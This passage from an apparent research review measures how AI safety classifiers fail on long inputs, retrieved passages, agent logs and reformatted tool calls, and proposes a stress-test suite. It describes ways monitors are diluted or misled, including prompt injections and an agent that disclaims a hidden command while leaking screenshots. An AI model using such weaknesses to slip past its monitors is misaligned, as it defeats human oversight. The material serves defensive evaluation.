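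Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes. It needs no labels, but it doesn't show whether a change was an improvement, so they separately counted the correct verdicts that became wrong.

| | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five classifiers | 3% to 24% | 5% to 15% |
| Share of flips that undid a correct verdict | 72% | 64% |

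Every query was harmful, so the loss of recall on inputs follows from these quantities:

fall in recall = flip rate × (share of flips that undid a correct verdict − share that corrected a wrong one)

Llama Guard 4 had the highest flip rate, 24%, and about 90% of its flips changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. As a result, its recall fell by about 19 points, compared with an average of 7.3 points across the five classifiers.

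The 64% figure for outputs is based on much less data. The replies had no labels, so the researchers judged a sample of 30 flips per classifier by hand. They later judged ten flips per classifier on replies to harmless queries.

| Classifier | Correct verdicts undone, harmful queries | Correct verdicts undone, harmless queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 17 of 30 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
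| Llama Guard 4 | 24 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 22 of 30 | 4 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 23 of 30 | 3 of 10 |

For Llama Guard 3, most of the flips on harmful queries were corrections. She et al. take the 64% as a sign that classifiers start to miss harmful replies they previously caught. That explains only some of the flips, because 93 of the 200 in the table went from "safe" to "unsafe". Only 73 of the 200 were corrections, so at least 20 must have been new false alarms on harmless replies.

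A classifier that is stable on inputs may not be stable on outputs. Of the five classifiers, gpt-oss-20B was the second most stable on inputs and the least stable on outputs. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on inputs but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on outputs.

### Which part of the added text matters

She and her colleagues then changed one component at a time. The number of passages made little difference to the flip rate. On outputs, gpt-oss-20B flipped 12.4% of its verdicts with one passage and 15.5% with eight, and the other classifiers' rates rose even less. They conclude that length is probably not the main cause of the flips.

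That conclusion may be too strong, because dilution would also have most of its effect with the first passage. Adding one 1,000-character passage to a 15-word query cuts the query's share of the input from 100% to about 8%, and adding five cuts it to about 2%. Going from one passage to ten also raised the share of input flips that undid a correct verdict, from 55.1% to 94.7% for Llama Guard 4 and from 50.4% to 75.1% for Llama Guard 3.

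The relevance of the retrieved passages had a modest effect. Replacing the matching passages with random ones lowered the rate of flipped output verdicts in four of the five classifiers, by 1.4 to 2.6 points. On inputs, random passages caused fewer flips in three classifiers and more in the other two. The search method mattered somewhat more. The main test used BM25, which matches keywords. Contriever, which matches passages by meaning, led to fewer input flips in all five classifiers, but many remained.

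The number of flips also depended on which model wrote the reply. Replies from Google's Gemma 7B caused the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in gpt-oss-20B, and nobody has explained why.

One test used 1,569 harmless queries from XSTest and OR-Bench, many of which look alarming. Adding harmless passages flipped about 14% of the input verdicts. Only a third of those flips undid a correct verdict and the rest corrected false positives, so the false-positive rate fell. Harmless passages therefore push input verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the query is harmful. The effect resembles raising the threshold, so lowering it might recover some of the lost recall. The study compared verdicts, not scores, so its results don't show how much recall would return.

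### Two remedies that helped a little

The first remedy was to set gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort to high, which lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. Its input flips were also less one-sided, but it still missed more harmful queries with the passages than without them. gpt-oss-20B used up its token limit before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so the researchers left it out of this test.

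The second was a new prompt, which warned the classifier that the user's message might contain retrieved documents and told it to ignore them. This lowered the flip rate of all five classifiers on outputs, but of only three on inputs. For four of the five classifiers, it also raised the share of flips on inputs that changed a correct verdict to a wrong one.

For inputs, an operator who controls the software can more simply send the classifier only the query. The classifier then can't detect malicious instructions in retrieved documents, so those would need a separate check.

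### Whole agent logs

Agent logs changed results far more than retrieved passages did. *AprielGuard* tests the same classifiers on public sets of harmful content and on 4,326 agent logs of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Recall, public sets | Recall, agent logs | False-positive rate, public sets | False-positive rate, agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict mode | 94% | 25% | 18% | 2% |
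| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose mode | 87% | 5% | 9% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 90% | 28% | 15% | 1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 86% | 86% | 13% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 86% | 46% | 14% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68% | 23% | 5% | 5% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 52% | 3% | 7% | 0% |
| AprielGuard | 89% | 77% | 11% | 2% |

Most of the classifiers passed nearly all the logs, harmful or not. Granite Guardian 3.2's recall looks unchanged, but it flagged 83% of the harmless logs, so it could barely tell them from harmful ones. Upgrading to Granite Guardian 3.3 would have replaced these false alarms with missed harmful logs.

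F1 does not reflect this difference. Granite Guardian 3.2 has a higher F1 on the agent logs (71%) than gpt-oss-safeguard (62%), although gpt-oss-safeguard is far more usable. About 59% of the logs are harmful, so flagging every log would give an F1 of about 74%, higher than that of every classifier in the comparison except AprielGuard.

AprielGuard, ServiceNow's model, scored highest on the company's internal benchmark. ServiceNow also trained it on synthetic agent workflows, while the other models were trained mostly on prompts and replies. AprielGuard's lead may therefore be smaller on logs from another source.

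The two sets of columns also differ in more than format, because the logs are much longer than the public texts and contain different harms. ServiceNow's researchers placed attacks in tool parameters, memory, reasoning steps and messages between agents, and 94% of the harmful logs contain an attack. Length alone probably can't explain the drop, because strict Qwen3Guard still caught 62.8% of harmful passages inside 16,384 words of Wikipedia filler.

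*AgentDoG* reports a similar pattern on ATBench, a set of 250 safe and 250 unsafe logs with about nine turns each. Four language models labelled the logs. Human reviewers then checked all 227 logs on which the models disagreed and a fifth of the rest. The paper's precision and recall determine the false-positive rates below because the two classes are the same size.

| Classifier | Harmful recall | False-positive rate |
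|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 97.6% | 17.6% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 95.6% | 10.0% |
| PolyGuard | 87.6% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 80.8% | 6.4% |
| ShieldAgent | 58.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 52.8% | 29.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.2% | 0.8% |

This comparison partly reflects differences between the templates. The prompted models received AgentDoG's instructions, which cover the whole log, while Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard used their own templates and judged only the last message. When an unsafe log ends with a harmless message, these two guard models are therefore right to answer "safe". They might catch much more if an operator ran them after every step.

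The laboratory fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a general model, into the 4B version of AgentDoG, so comparing the two helps to separate the effect of training from the effect of the instructions. With the same instructions and no safety training, Qwen3-4B caught about half of the unsafe logs and flagged almost 30% of the safe ones. After training, it caught 95.6% of the unsafe logs and flagged a third as many safe ones.

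That improvement may be larger on ATBench than elsewhere, because the laboratory generated ATBench with the same process as AgentDoG's training data, though with a separate collection of tools. On ASSE-Safety, an outside benchmark of agents' own mistakes, the 4B AgentDoG had an F1 of 81.2%. ShieldAgent, an earlier guard model for agents, had 82.9%.

### One tool call at a time

Classifying a log after the agent has finished is too late to stop it. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers can judge each tool call before it runs. Every test item contains the user's request, the steps so far and the next call the agent proposes. The researchers labelled each call safe, controversial or unsafe, and their main results count controversial calls as unsafe.

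The items come from three agent benchmarks. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. In ASB and AgentDojo, many of the unsafe calls come from prompt injections. ASB includes tools that are harmful in themselves, while AgentDojo has ordinary tools that an agent can use with risky arguments. The table gives recall and then the false-positive rate, which is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures and label counts.

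| Classifier | AgentHarm (731 calls) | ASB (5,237 calls) | AgentDojo (1,220 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81.3% / 18.0% | 15.5% / 8.5% | 21.9% / 3.8% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 85.0% / 30.6% | 7.6% / 3.3% | 1.7% / 1.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 95.6% / 91.3% | 52.3% / 37.3% | 97.2% / 53.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 96.2% / 78.2% | 60.1% / 28.8% | 100.0% / 62.2% |
| TS-Guard | 97.0% / 46.1% | 93.9% / 4.0% | 89.5% / 7.4% |

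All three sets consist of tool calls, yet Qwen3Guard caught 85% of the unsafe calls in one and under 2% in another. The log format alone evidently doesn't stop Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard from detecting harm. They do fairly well when the user's request is openly harmful, the kind of text they were trained on. After a prompt injection, the user's request is harmless and the call may look ordinary, like one that sends an email to an address the user never mentioned. A classifier can recognise the problem only by comparing the call with what the user wanted.

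GPT-4o and ShieldAgent had the opposite weakness on AgentDojo, catching nearly every unsafe call but also flagging more than half of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues suggest that an injection anywhere in the history was enough to trigger a flag, even when the agent had ignored it.

The researchers trained their own guard model, TS-Guard, to judge three things in turn: whether the request is harmful, whether the proposed call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe. Its training data included three of the ten subject areas in ASB, and the test used the other seven, so AgentDojo is a better test of how it handles a new source. TS-Guard did well on AgentDojo, but on AgentHarm it flagged 46.1% of the safe calls, although some of these may be harmless first steps in a harmful task.

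A flag's effect on users' tasks depends on what the system does next. On AgentDojo, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 26.9% of users' tasks and 56.2% of attackers' tasks. When the system aborted any task that TS-Guard flagged as compromised, attackers' success fell to about 1% and users' success fell to 20.8%. When the system instead sent TS-Guard's explanation back to the agent and let it continue, attackers' success was still about 1%, but users' success rose to 42.8%.

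### Conversations and written reasoning

Adding a single reply to a prompt doesn't seem to make guard models less accurate. *AprielGuard* reports results on both XSTest's prompts and a set of replies to them, and in all 11 sets of results without written reasoning, F1 was slightly higher on the replies. The share of harmful items is much lower in the reply set, which would normally reduce F1. But many of the harmless replies may be easy to classify, because a refusal is obviously safe.

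There is less evidence on longer conversations. Kang and colleagues used tidy, machine-written conversations, and Kramár and colleagues both trained and tested their probes on multi-turn conversations. Neither test shows how well a classifier handles a new kind of conversation, such as one where the user builds up to a harmful request over many ordinary turns.

Written reasoning poses a different problem because a model may describe a harmful option in order to reject it. Without chunking, the six guard models that Chen and colleagues studied had an average false-positive rate 8 percentage points higher on replies from reasoning models than in the main filler test. The texts in the two tests also differ in other ways, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

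An agent's reasoning can also make a harmful log look safe. One unsafe log in *AgentDoG* contains a hidden command to forward data over WhatsApp. The agent writes that it has noticed the command and will not carry it out. It then treats a different instruction in a performance report as urgent and sends screenshots to an unverified number. A classifier that relied on the agent's stated intention would label this log safe.

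### Training on the same case in several formats

Training a guard model on more formats should help if it fails on agent logs because it has seen only prompts and replies. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and used a language model to rewrite each as a conversation, as logs of a single agent and as logs of several agents working together. With the original prompts and replies, this gave 8,482 training texts.

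They used these texts to fine-tune the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Besides training on labels, they added a contrastive objective, which rewards the model for representing different versions of the same case similarly. Another objective penalises the model when its confidence doesn't match how reliably it classifies the other versions, with a larger penalty for overconfidence than for underconfidence.

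They tested the result on ATBench and on two benchmarks, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, that supply a policy with each item. The table gives F1.

| Classifier | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% |
| The same model after ordinary training on all formats | 46.7% | 55.0% | 65.5% |
| UniGuard (0.6B), with both extra objectives | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% |
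| AgentDoG (4B) | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 66.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% |

Specialised guard models often do badly outside their specialty. PolicyGuard, which checks agent logs against a policy, has the highest score on its own benchmark and one of the lowest on ATBench. Most of UniGuard's gain over the original Qwen3Guard comes from training on more formats, and most of the rest comes from the contrastive objective. Average F1 on ordinary prompts and replies fell by only 0.35 points.

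Pham and colleagues removed one format at a time from the training data and found that the agent logs mattered most. F1 on ATBench fell by about four points without the single-agent logs and barely changed without the conversations. These results are weak evidence about accuracy on conversations themselves, since the paper gives no separate score for them.

If half of ATBench's logs are unsafe, as in the version that *AgentDoG* describes, a classifier that flagged every log would have an F1 of 66.7%, slightly above UniGuard's. Without recall and the false-positive rate, readers can't tell from the F1 how well UniGuard separates safe logs from unsafe ones. The two papers also report different ATBench scores for the same classifiers. AgentDoG's F1 is 93.0% in its own paper and 71.1% in the UniGuard paper, and GPT-5.2's is 90.7% in the AgentDoG paper and 66.5% in the UniGuard paper. They may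 have used different versions of the benchmark or different instructions.

ATBench was also only partly new to UniGuard. Its log layout was new, but UniGuard had trained on other agent logs. The 14 types of failure in those training logs match almost one for one with the 14 in AgentDoG's classification, which ATBench is based on. The test therefore shows transfer to a new log layout more than to new kinds of harm.

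UniGuard's clearest advantage is in its confidence scores. Pham and colleagues used their own data to set a confidence threshold at which the model would classify at least 80% of cases itself and pass the rest to a human or a stronger model. At that threshold, the full version classified 73% of the logs in ATBench, while the version without the confidence objective classified only 34%. The full version was less accurate on the logs it classified, with an F1 of 75.0% compared with 87.5%.

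## What a stress-test suite should vary

The failures described so far come from separate experiments, each with its own texts, classifiers and labelling rules, so it is hard to tell whether a guard model that does well on long inputs also does well in Arabic or on agent logs. A stress-test suite would test the same passages under all of these conditions, so that a drop in accuracy could be traced to the condition that caused it. The suite below is a proposal that nobody has built, and other choices of length, language and format would also be reasonable.

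*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted an approach from software engineering to test language models. Its method, CheckList, has three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks one behaviour with simple examples. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output, and a directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. One invariance test changed the place names in messages to airlines, which should not affect how positive the messages sound. Google's commercial sentiment classifier failed this test 20.8% of the time. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

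All three types suit safety classifiers. A short harmful passage on its own tests minimum functionality. Adding harmless text around it tests invariance, and replacing it with a harmless version tests whether the output changes in the expected direction. The suite needs the passage on its own because if a classifier misses it there, length isn't the cause. Heimann and colleagues found this kind of failure with instructions written in the style of a contract.

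### Factors and levels

The suite would vary eight factors, each linked to a failure that someone has already measured.

| Factor | Proposed levels | Evidence for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | Bare passage (about 64 words), 512, 2,048, 8,192, 32,768 and 131,072 words | Guard models' average recall fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768 |
| Share of harmful text | One passage (0.8% of an 8,192-word input), 10%, 50% | Dilution explains roughly two thirds of that fall |
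| Position of harmful text | Start, one quarter, middle, three quarters, end | In 16,384-word prompts, recall was 31 points higher at the ends than between them |
| Filler | Unrelated articles, articles on the same topic, conversations, code | Recall was 15 to 27 points higher in code than in conversations |
| Language | English, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Swahili | WildGuard's F1 was 36 points lower in Arabic than in English |
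| Format | Standalone prompt, conversation, prompt with retrieved documents, agent log | Qwen3Guard's recall was 94% on public sets and 25% on agent logs |
| Text to classify | Prompt, reply to a harmless prompt, reply to a harmful prompt | Harmful prompts make guard models more likely to flag the reply |
| Data source | Public benchmark, newly written text, real traffic | Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91% on public prompts and 34% on new ones |

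The longest inputs have about 175,000 tokens, somewhat more than the history at a coding agent's median step. Many guard models can't read that much at once, so for them the suite would test whatever the operator does instead, such as splitting the input into chunks or cutting off the end.

To vary the share of harmful text without changing the length, the builder needs several different harmful passages on one topic. Repeating a single passage, as in the repeated-passage control, would make the text very unnatural.

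Chinese is on the list because it came second to English in the OpenRouter data, and Hindi because one HaloGuard model flagged two thirds of harmless Hindi prompts. Swahili represents languages with much less training data. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* similarly covers languages with different amounts of available data, with German and French at the top of the scale, Turkish below them, and Swahili and Amharic near the bottom. Operators should substitute the languages their own users write in.

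Using the same passages in every language leaves out harms that exist in only one of them. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of hate speech tests, dropped its English predecessor's tests of reclaimed slurs because most of its other languages had no direct equivalent. So the suite also needs a smaller set of passages that native speakers write from scratch.

A stress-test suite should pair both harmless and harmful prompts with both harmless and harmful replies, as *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, does. On that benchmark, harmful prompts made classifiers more likely to flag the reply whatever it contained, and even the best classifier tended to underestimate harmful replies to harmless prompts. A test set in which harmful replies always follow harmful prompts would hide both problems.

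### Matched harmful and harmless versions

Building the suite starts with short passages that reviewers have labelled under one written policy. Each harmful passage then gets a harmless version that is as similar as possible. *HateCheck* (2020), an English test suite, built every non-hateful example this way, pairing "I hate immigrants" with "I love immigrants".

Matching also prevents length from revealing the label. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026), a study of classifiers for medical chatbots, generated 1,800 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same medical conditions. The harmful requests averaged 123.5 characters and the harmless ones 123.8.

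*HaloGuard 1.0* gives a useful method for writing harmless versions of longer harmful texts, which is to keep the topic and as much of the alarming vocabulary as possible but replace the harmful purpose with a legitimate one. However, the paper's harmless versions also name several real laws, cases or agencies and end with a statement that the content must not give operational detail. If only the harmless texts have these features, a classifier can learn to detect them instead of the difference in purpose. A test should use the method but leave out both features.

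A builder can check for leftover clues by training a simple word-counting classifier on some of the pairs and testing it on pairs about other topics. If it does much better than chance, the two versions probably still differ in style.

Both versions then go into the same filler, at the same position and in the same format. If a classifier flags both, its verdict probably comes from the topic or the surroundings, not the harm. Chen and colleagues placed each passage in both related and unrelated filler, but their harmful and harmless inputs contained different passages, so their test doesn't allow this comparison.

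### Rechecking labels and separating sources

The text around a passage can change the correct label. For example, an agent's log that contains a malicious instruction may be harmless if the agent refuses it. Rewriting a passage can also remove the harm. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini disguise attack requests as stories, they used a language model to check that the monitored model's response was still harmful. Every finished input in the suite needs a similar check, under the same policy as the original passage.

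Language models can do most of the labelling. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which introduced guard models for AI agents, describes a vote among seven models. The vote keeps a label if at least four models agree on it and otherwise discards the item as ambiguous. If all seven models choose between two labels, one label always gets at least four votes, so the rule discards an item only if some models give neither label. A stricter suite would send close votes to human reviewers. It would also exclude the classifiers being tested from the vote, because items they helped to label would favour them.

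Human review can follow *PIDS-Bench*, which had a second annotator relabel 200 of its harmless prompts without seeing the original labels or any detector's predictions. The two annotators agreed on whether the prompt was harmless in 199 of the 200 cases. Reviewers can't read thousands of inputs of 131,072 words each, but they can read each passage with a few hundred words on either side, and a separate sample of the filler.

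The next step is to separate the data into sets for training, threshold-setting and testing, with all versions of a passage, including translations and long versions, in the same set. *PIDS-Bench* applies this rule to paraphrases and disguised attacks. Without it, much of the training data can leak into the test. Kramár and colleagues found that 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks came from short requests that were also in the training data, and they removed those attacks from the test.

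Leave-one-dataset-out testing shows that separate passages are not enough if they come from the same dataset. The suite should therefore use two sources to set thresholds and three others for testing. Every source should contain both harmful and harmless examples, whereas 11 of the 17 held-out datasets in Fomin's collection contained only one kind. Kramár and colleagues took everyday traffic from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing.

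The tester then fixes the threshold before running any stress condition. Each new version of a classifier needs its own threshold, even if little has changed. *PIDS-Bench* trained one detector five times with different random seeds, and the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

### Controls that change one thing

*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) provides a good model for these controls. It tests whether a classifier's verdict depends on how an agent writes a tool call. Benchmarks usually present tool calls in JSON, a structured data format, but coding agents often act through shell commands or Python code. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 1,938 proposed calls from AgentDojo and AgentHarm and used a program to rewrite each one in both forms. The program then converted each version back to confirm that the tool and its arguments were the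 same. The user's request, the history and the label did not change.

The table gives false-positive rates on the AgentDojo calls.

| Classifier | False-positive rate, JSON | Change with shell commands, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | 63% | +29.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 8% | +2.5 |
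| Gemini 3.8 Flash, prompted | 1% | 0.0 |

TS-Guard and StepGuard look similar on JSON calls, but an operator whose agent uses a shell would get far more false alarms from TS-Guard. Three of the others (Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent) judge plans or whole logs and started from weak results, so the changes in their results are better evidence of instability than of their usual accuracy. A short program that converts the command back to JSON completely removes the effect of these simple rewrites.

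Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran placebos, changes that should have no effect. One added a space after the call, and another added a tool definition that the call didn't use. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed under the placebo from the share that changed under the rewrite. Some hosted models give different answers to the same input, so some verdicts can change even without a rewrite. With Llama 4 Maverick, the unused tool definition alone raised recall on AgentDojo by 3.7 points. Without a placebo, a tester might have attributed that increase to the Python code.

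The suite can use the same idea for its other factors. For length, a placebo could replace the filler with other text of the same kind and length. For language, *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* translated only the user's request and required names, amounts and quoted strings to stay the same. It also ran a classifier that never received the request, so translation could not affect its verdicts. Any change in those verdicts would have meant that something else differed between the runs.

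### How many items the suite needs

Near a recall of 90%, a margin of error of 5 points at 95% confidence requires

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138.3

or 139 items. The margin is wider when recall is closer to 50%. At exactly 50%, 139 items give a margin of 8.3 points, and a 5-point margin needs 385 items.

Six lengths, five languages, four formats and two labels make 240 test conditions, which require 33,360 items at 139 items per condition. Adding every level of the other five factors would multiply the number of items by 540, to about 18 million, so no suite can test every combination.

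The smallest alternative design starts from a baseline, such as a 512-word standalone prompt in English, and changes one factor at a time. The baseline, five other lengths, four other languages and three other formats make 13 settings, or 26 conditions with both labels. This takes only 3,614 items, but it cannot detect interactions, where two changes together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Chen and colleagues found a large interaction between length and position, with position mattering far more in long prompts than in short ones.

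A compromise adds the pairs of changes that seem most likely to interact:

- lengths of 8,192 and 32,768 words in each of the four other languages (8 settings)
- the same two lengths in each of the three other formats (6 settings)
- Hindi in each of the three other formats (3 settings)

With the original 13, this makes 30 settings and 60 conditions. The token counts below assume four tokens for every three words, which is too low for some languages.

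| Design | Conditions | Items | Tokens per classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 26 | 3,614 | 66 million |
| Compromise | 60 | 8,340 | 173 million |
| Every combination | 240 | 33,360 | 1.3 billion |

The compromise uses a quarter of the items and about an eighth of the tokens of the full design. It would still miss a problem that appears only when three factors change together, such as one that occurs only in long Hindi agent logs.

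The suite can vary the other five factors one at a time, starting from an 8,192-word standalone prompt in English with the harmful passage in the middle. The starting prompt is long because position and share matter much less in short inputs. Two other shares, four positions, three fillers, two kinds of reply and two data sources add 13 settings and 3,614 items, which brings the total to 11,954 items in 86 conditions.

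People don't need to write or check all of these by hand, because software can add the filler to short passages. The main design needs 1,390 passages, made from 139 matched pairs in five languages. The extra sources and higher shares need more. Running the tests may be affordable. Demirkiran and Ernstberger spent about $200 on tokens and $32 on computing time for their main comparison, though their inputs were mostly much shorter than the longest ones proposed here.

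Using the same passages in every condition also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a classifier catches 125 of 139 passages at 512 words and 111 at 8,192, a fall of about 10 points. With unrelated passages in the two conditions, the margin of error on that fall would be 8.3 points. With the same passages, it depends only on the verdicts that change:

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

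where b is the number of passages that the classifier catches only in the shorter input and c the number it catches only in the longer one. If b is 16 and c is 2, the margin is 5.7 points. Unrelated samples would need about 290 passages per condition to match that.

The passages within a condition should all be different, however. Placing 28 passages in five positions gives 140 inputs, but the verdicts on one passage are likely to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 140 inputs are worth only about 47 independent ones:

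140 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 47

### Very low false-positive rates

A sample of 139 harmless items can reveal a false-positive rate of 60%, but it can't distinguish 0.1% from 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent items is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper bound on the rate:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a classifier raises no false alarms on 139 items, the upper bound on its false alarm rate is about 2%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 items with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would have 1,000 false alarms a day.

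Long harmless inputs are usually the scarcest test data. Kramár and colleagues tested on 33,132 short harmless inputs but only 812 long ones. Their attention probe flagged none of the long ones, but its true false-positive rate on such inputs could still be as high as about 0.4%.

Testing 3,000 harmless items in all 30 settings of the compromise would take 90,000 items. A smaller option is to test them only in the three settings likely to matter most, which are short English prompts, long English documents and agent logs. That adds 9,000 items, for a total of 20,954. An operator with mostly Hindi-speaking users should choose Hindi instead of English. The suite gives each condition about the same number of items, so its results must be weighted by each condition's share of live traffic to estimate the overall error rate on that traffic.

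### Natural inputs beside synthetic ones

Most of the suite's long inputs are artificial, so a classifier could do well on them and badly in use. Other areas of machine learning have had this problem. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in practice. According to *Gated Domain Units for Multi-source Domain Generalization* (2022), the benchmark shows that methods that work well on synthetic shifts can fail badly on real ones. That finding concerns training methods, but a guard model that an operator chooses for its scores on synthetic inputs could also do badly on real ones.

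In Ronchetti's work on naturally long prompts, kNNGuard failed partly because its stored examples were short. But a test that put one harmful passage in harmless filler would have suggested dilution as the cause.

One problem with natural inputs is that few of them are harmful. *CG-Probes* (2026), a study of classifiers for patients' questions, used real logs that held only 28 questions of the most serious grade on one safety scale and two on another. The researchers kept all 30 for evaluation and rewrote real questions to create serious examples for training. But 30 items give a margin of about 11 points around a recall of 90%. Narrowing that margin to about 5 points takes 139 harmful requests, and if one request in 1,000 is harmful, finding that many means labelling about 139,000.

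Searching the logs with a classifier is quicker, but it finds only the harmful requests that the classifier catches. Recall measured on that sample will be too high for the same classifier and probably for similar ones. A random sample avoids this bias. If that costs too much, testers can combine several unrelated search methods, including user complaints and keyword searches.

Natural inputs also differ from each other in many ways at once, so a tester can't tell what caused a low score on them. The suite should include both natural and synthetic inputs. The 3,000 long harmless documents can be real contracts, reports and code, which need no inserted passage. A tester can also cut the harmful part out of a real harmful document and score it alone, like the bare passages in the synthetic tests.

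If two guard models rank differently on natural and synthetic inputs, the natural results are the better guide to which one to use, provided the sample is large enough and resembles the operator's traffic. The synthetic results are more useful for finding what to fix.

### Keeping the suite fresh

Developers will probably train on any public suite, deliberately or by accident. This can help, since guard models need more long, multilingual and agentic training data. It becomes a problem when a model learns the suite's style and its score rises more than its accuracy on other inputs.

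*PIDS-Bench* includes harmless prompts that discuss security in language resembling an attack, 600 written for the benchmark and 872 taken from public collections. Extra training on similar harmless prompts almost eliminated false positives on the prompts written for the benchmark. On those from public collections, the false-positive rate stayed far above the 10% target, even with more training examples. A suite containing only the prompts written for the benchmark would have missed this remaining problem.

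Chen and colleagues describe their data as a diagnostic test, not a training corpus, and allow access only for safety research, but this relies on users to comply. A safer plan is to publish the software that builds the suite and one set of passages for development, and to keep the test passages private. Demirkiran and Ernstberger have released code that can turn other benchmarks of tool calls into tests like theirs, so anyone with new labelled calls can make new test items with little work.

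Keeping the test files private makes it harder for outsiders to find wrong labels or check that nobody has changed the test. Before using the suite, the organisation running it could publish checksums, short codes that change if the files do. It could then release the passages when it retires them, so that others can verify the files and the labels. *PIDS-Bench* already publishes checksums for its public files.

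Private passages don't stay completely private, because testing a hosted classifier means sending them to the company that runs it. The suite therefore needs new passages regularly, perhaps every six months. New passages may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the tester should rerun a few open-weight guard models on every edition. Their weights stay the same, so a change in their scores beyond the margin of error means the test's difficulty has changed. If a newer model does much better on published passages than on private ones from the same edition, and the older open-weight models don't, the newer model was probably trained on the published ones.

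## How results should be reported

The proposed suite has 43 settings, so each classifier has 43 recall figures and 43 false-positive rates. Most readers want one number, usually F1. Artificial Analysis, for example, lists average F1 across its three datasets first, followed by latency, recall and the share of harmless prompts each classifier lets through. A single average makes products easy to rank, but it can hide the failures that a stress test is meant to find.

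### What a pooled score can hide

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, F1 depends only on recall R and the false-positive rate F:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + F)

A classifier with a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 5% has an F1 of 83.3%, and so does one with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 33%. The first misses a quarter of harmful texts. The second flags a third of harmless ones, which would make most products unusable.

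A result pooled across conditions mostly reflects whichever condition has the most items. In the Wikipedia filler test, strict Qwen3Guard caught 87.9% of harmful passages at 256 words and 33.5% at 32,768. If a test set had 950 harmful passages at 256 words and 50 at 32,768, pooled recall would be about 85%. That is less than three points below the recall for the short passages, although the model misses about two thirds of the long ones.

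AUC can be even more misleading when the share of harmful texts differs between conditions. Suppose half the test set consists of agent logs, 90% of them harmful, and the other half of chats, 10% of them harmful. A useless classifier gives every log a score of 0.8 and every chat 0.2. Within each format, its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. But if we draw one harmful and one harmless text from the whole set, there is an 81% chance that the harmful one is a log and the harmless one a chat, and an 18% chance that both have the same format and tie:

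pooled AUC = 0.81 + ½ × 0.18 = 0.90

The classifier has only learned to tell logs from chats.

### A reporting form

The form below is a proposal. It keeps the conditions separate and records the choices that affect the numbers.

| Entry | What to report |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version, instructions, policy, and any rule for splitting inputs into chunks |
| Threshold | Its value, the data used to set it, and confirmation that it stayed the same throughout |
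| Each test condition | Number of items, harmful recall and false-positive rate, with 95% intervals |
| Worst conditions | The lowest recall and the highest false-positive rate, and where each occurred |
| Invalid outputs | Their share of harmful and of harmless inputs, and whether the system blocks or passes them |
| Inputs cut short | Their share in each condition, and which part the software removed |
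| Cost | Tokens processed and time taken per input, at each length |

Kramár and colleagues come fairly close to this. They list four false-positive rates and five miss rates separately, for conditions such as long harmless traffic and multi-turn attacks. Their main chart combines the errors into one weighted rate and plots it against cost, so readers can see both the summary and the rates behind it.

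The usual margin of error doesn't work well near 0% or 100%. A classifier that catches all 139 harmful texts would get a margin of zero, as if its true recall were certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

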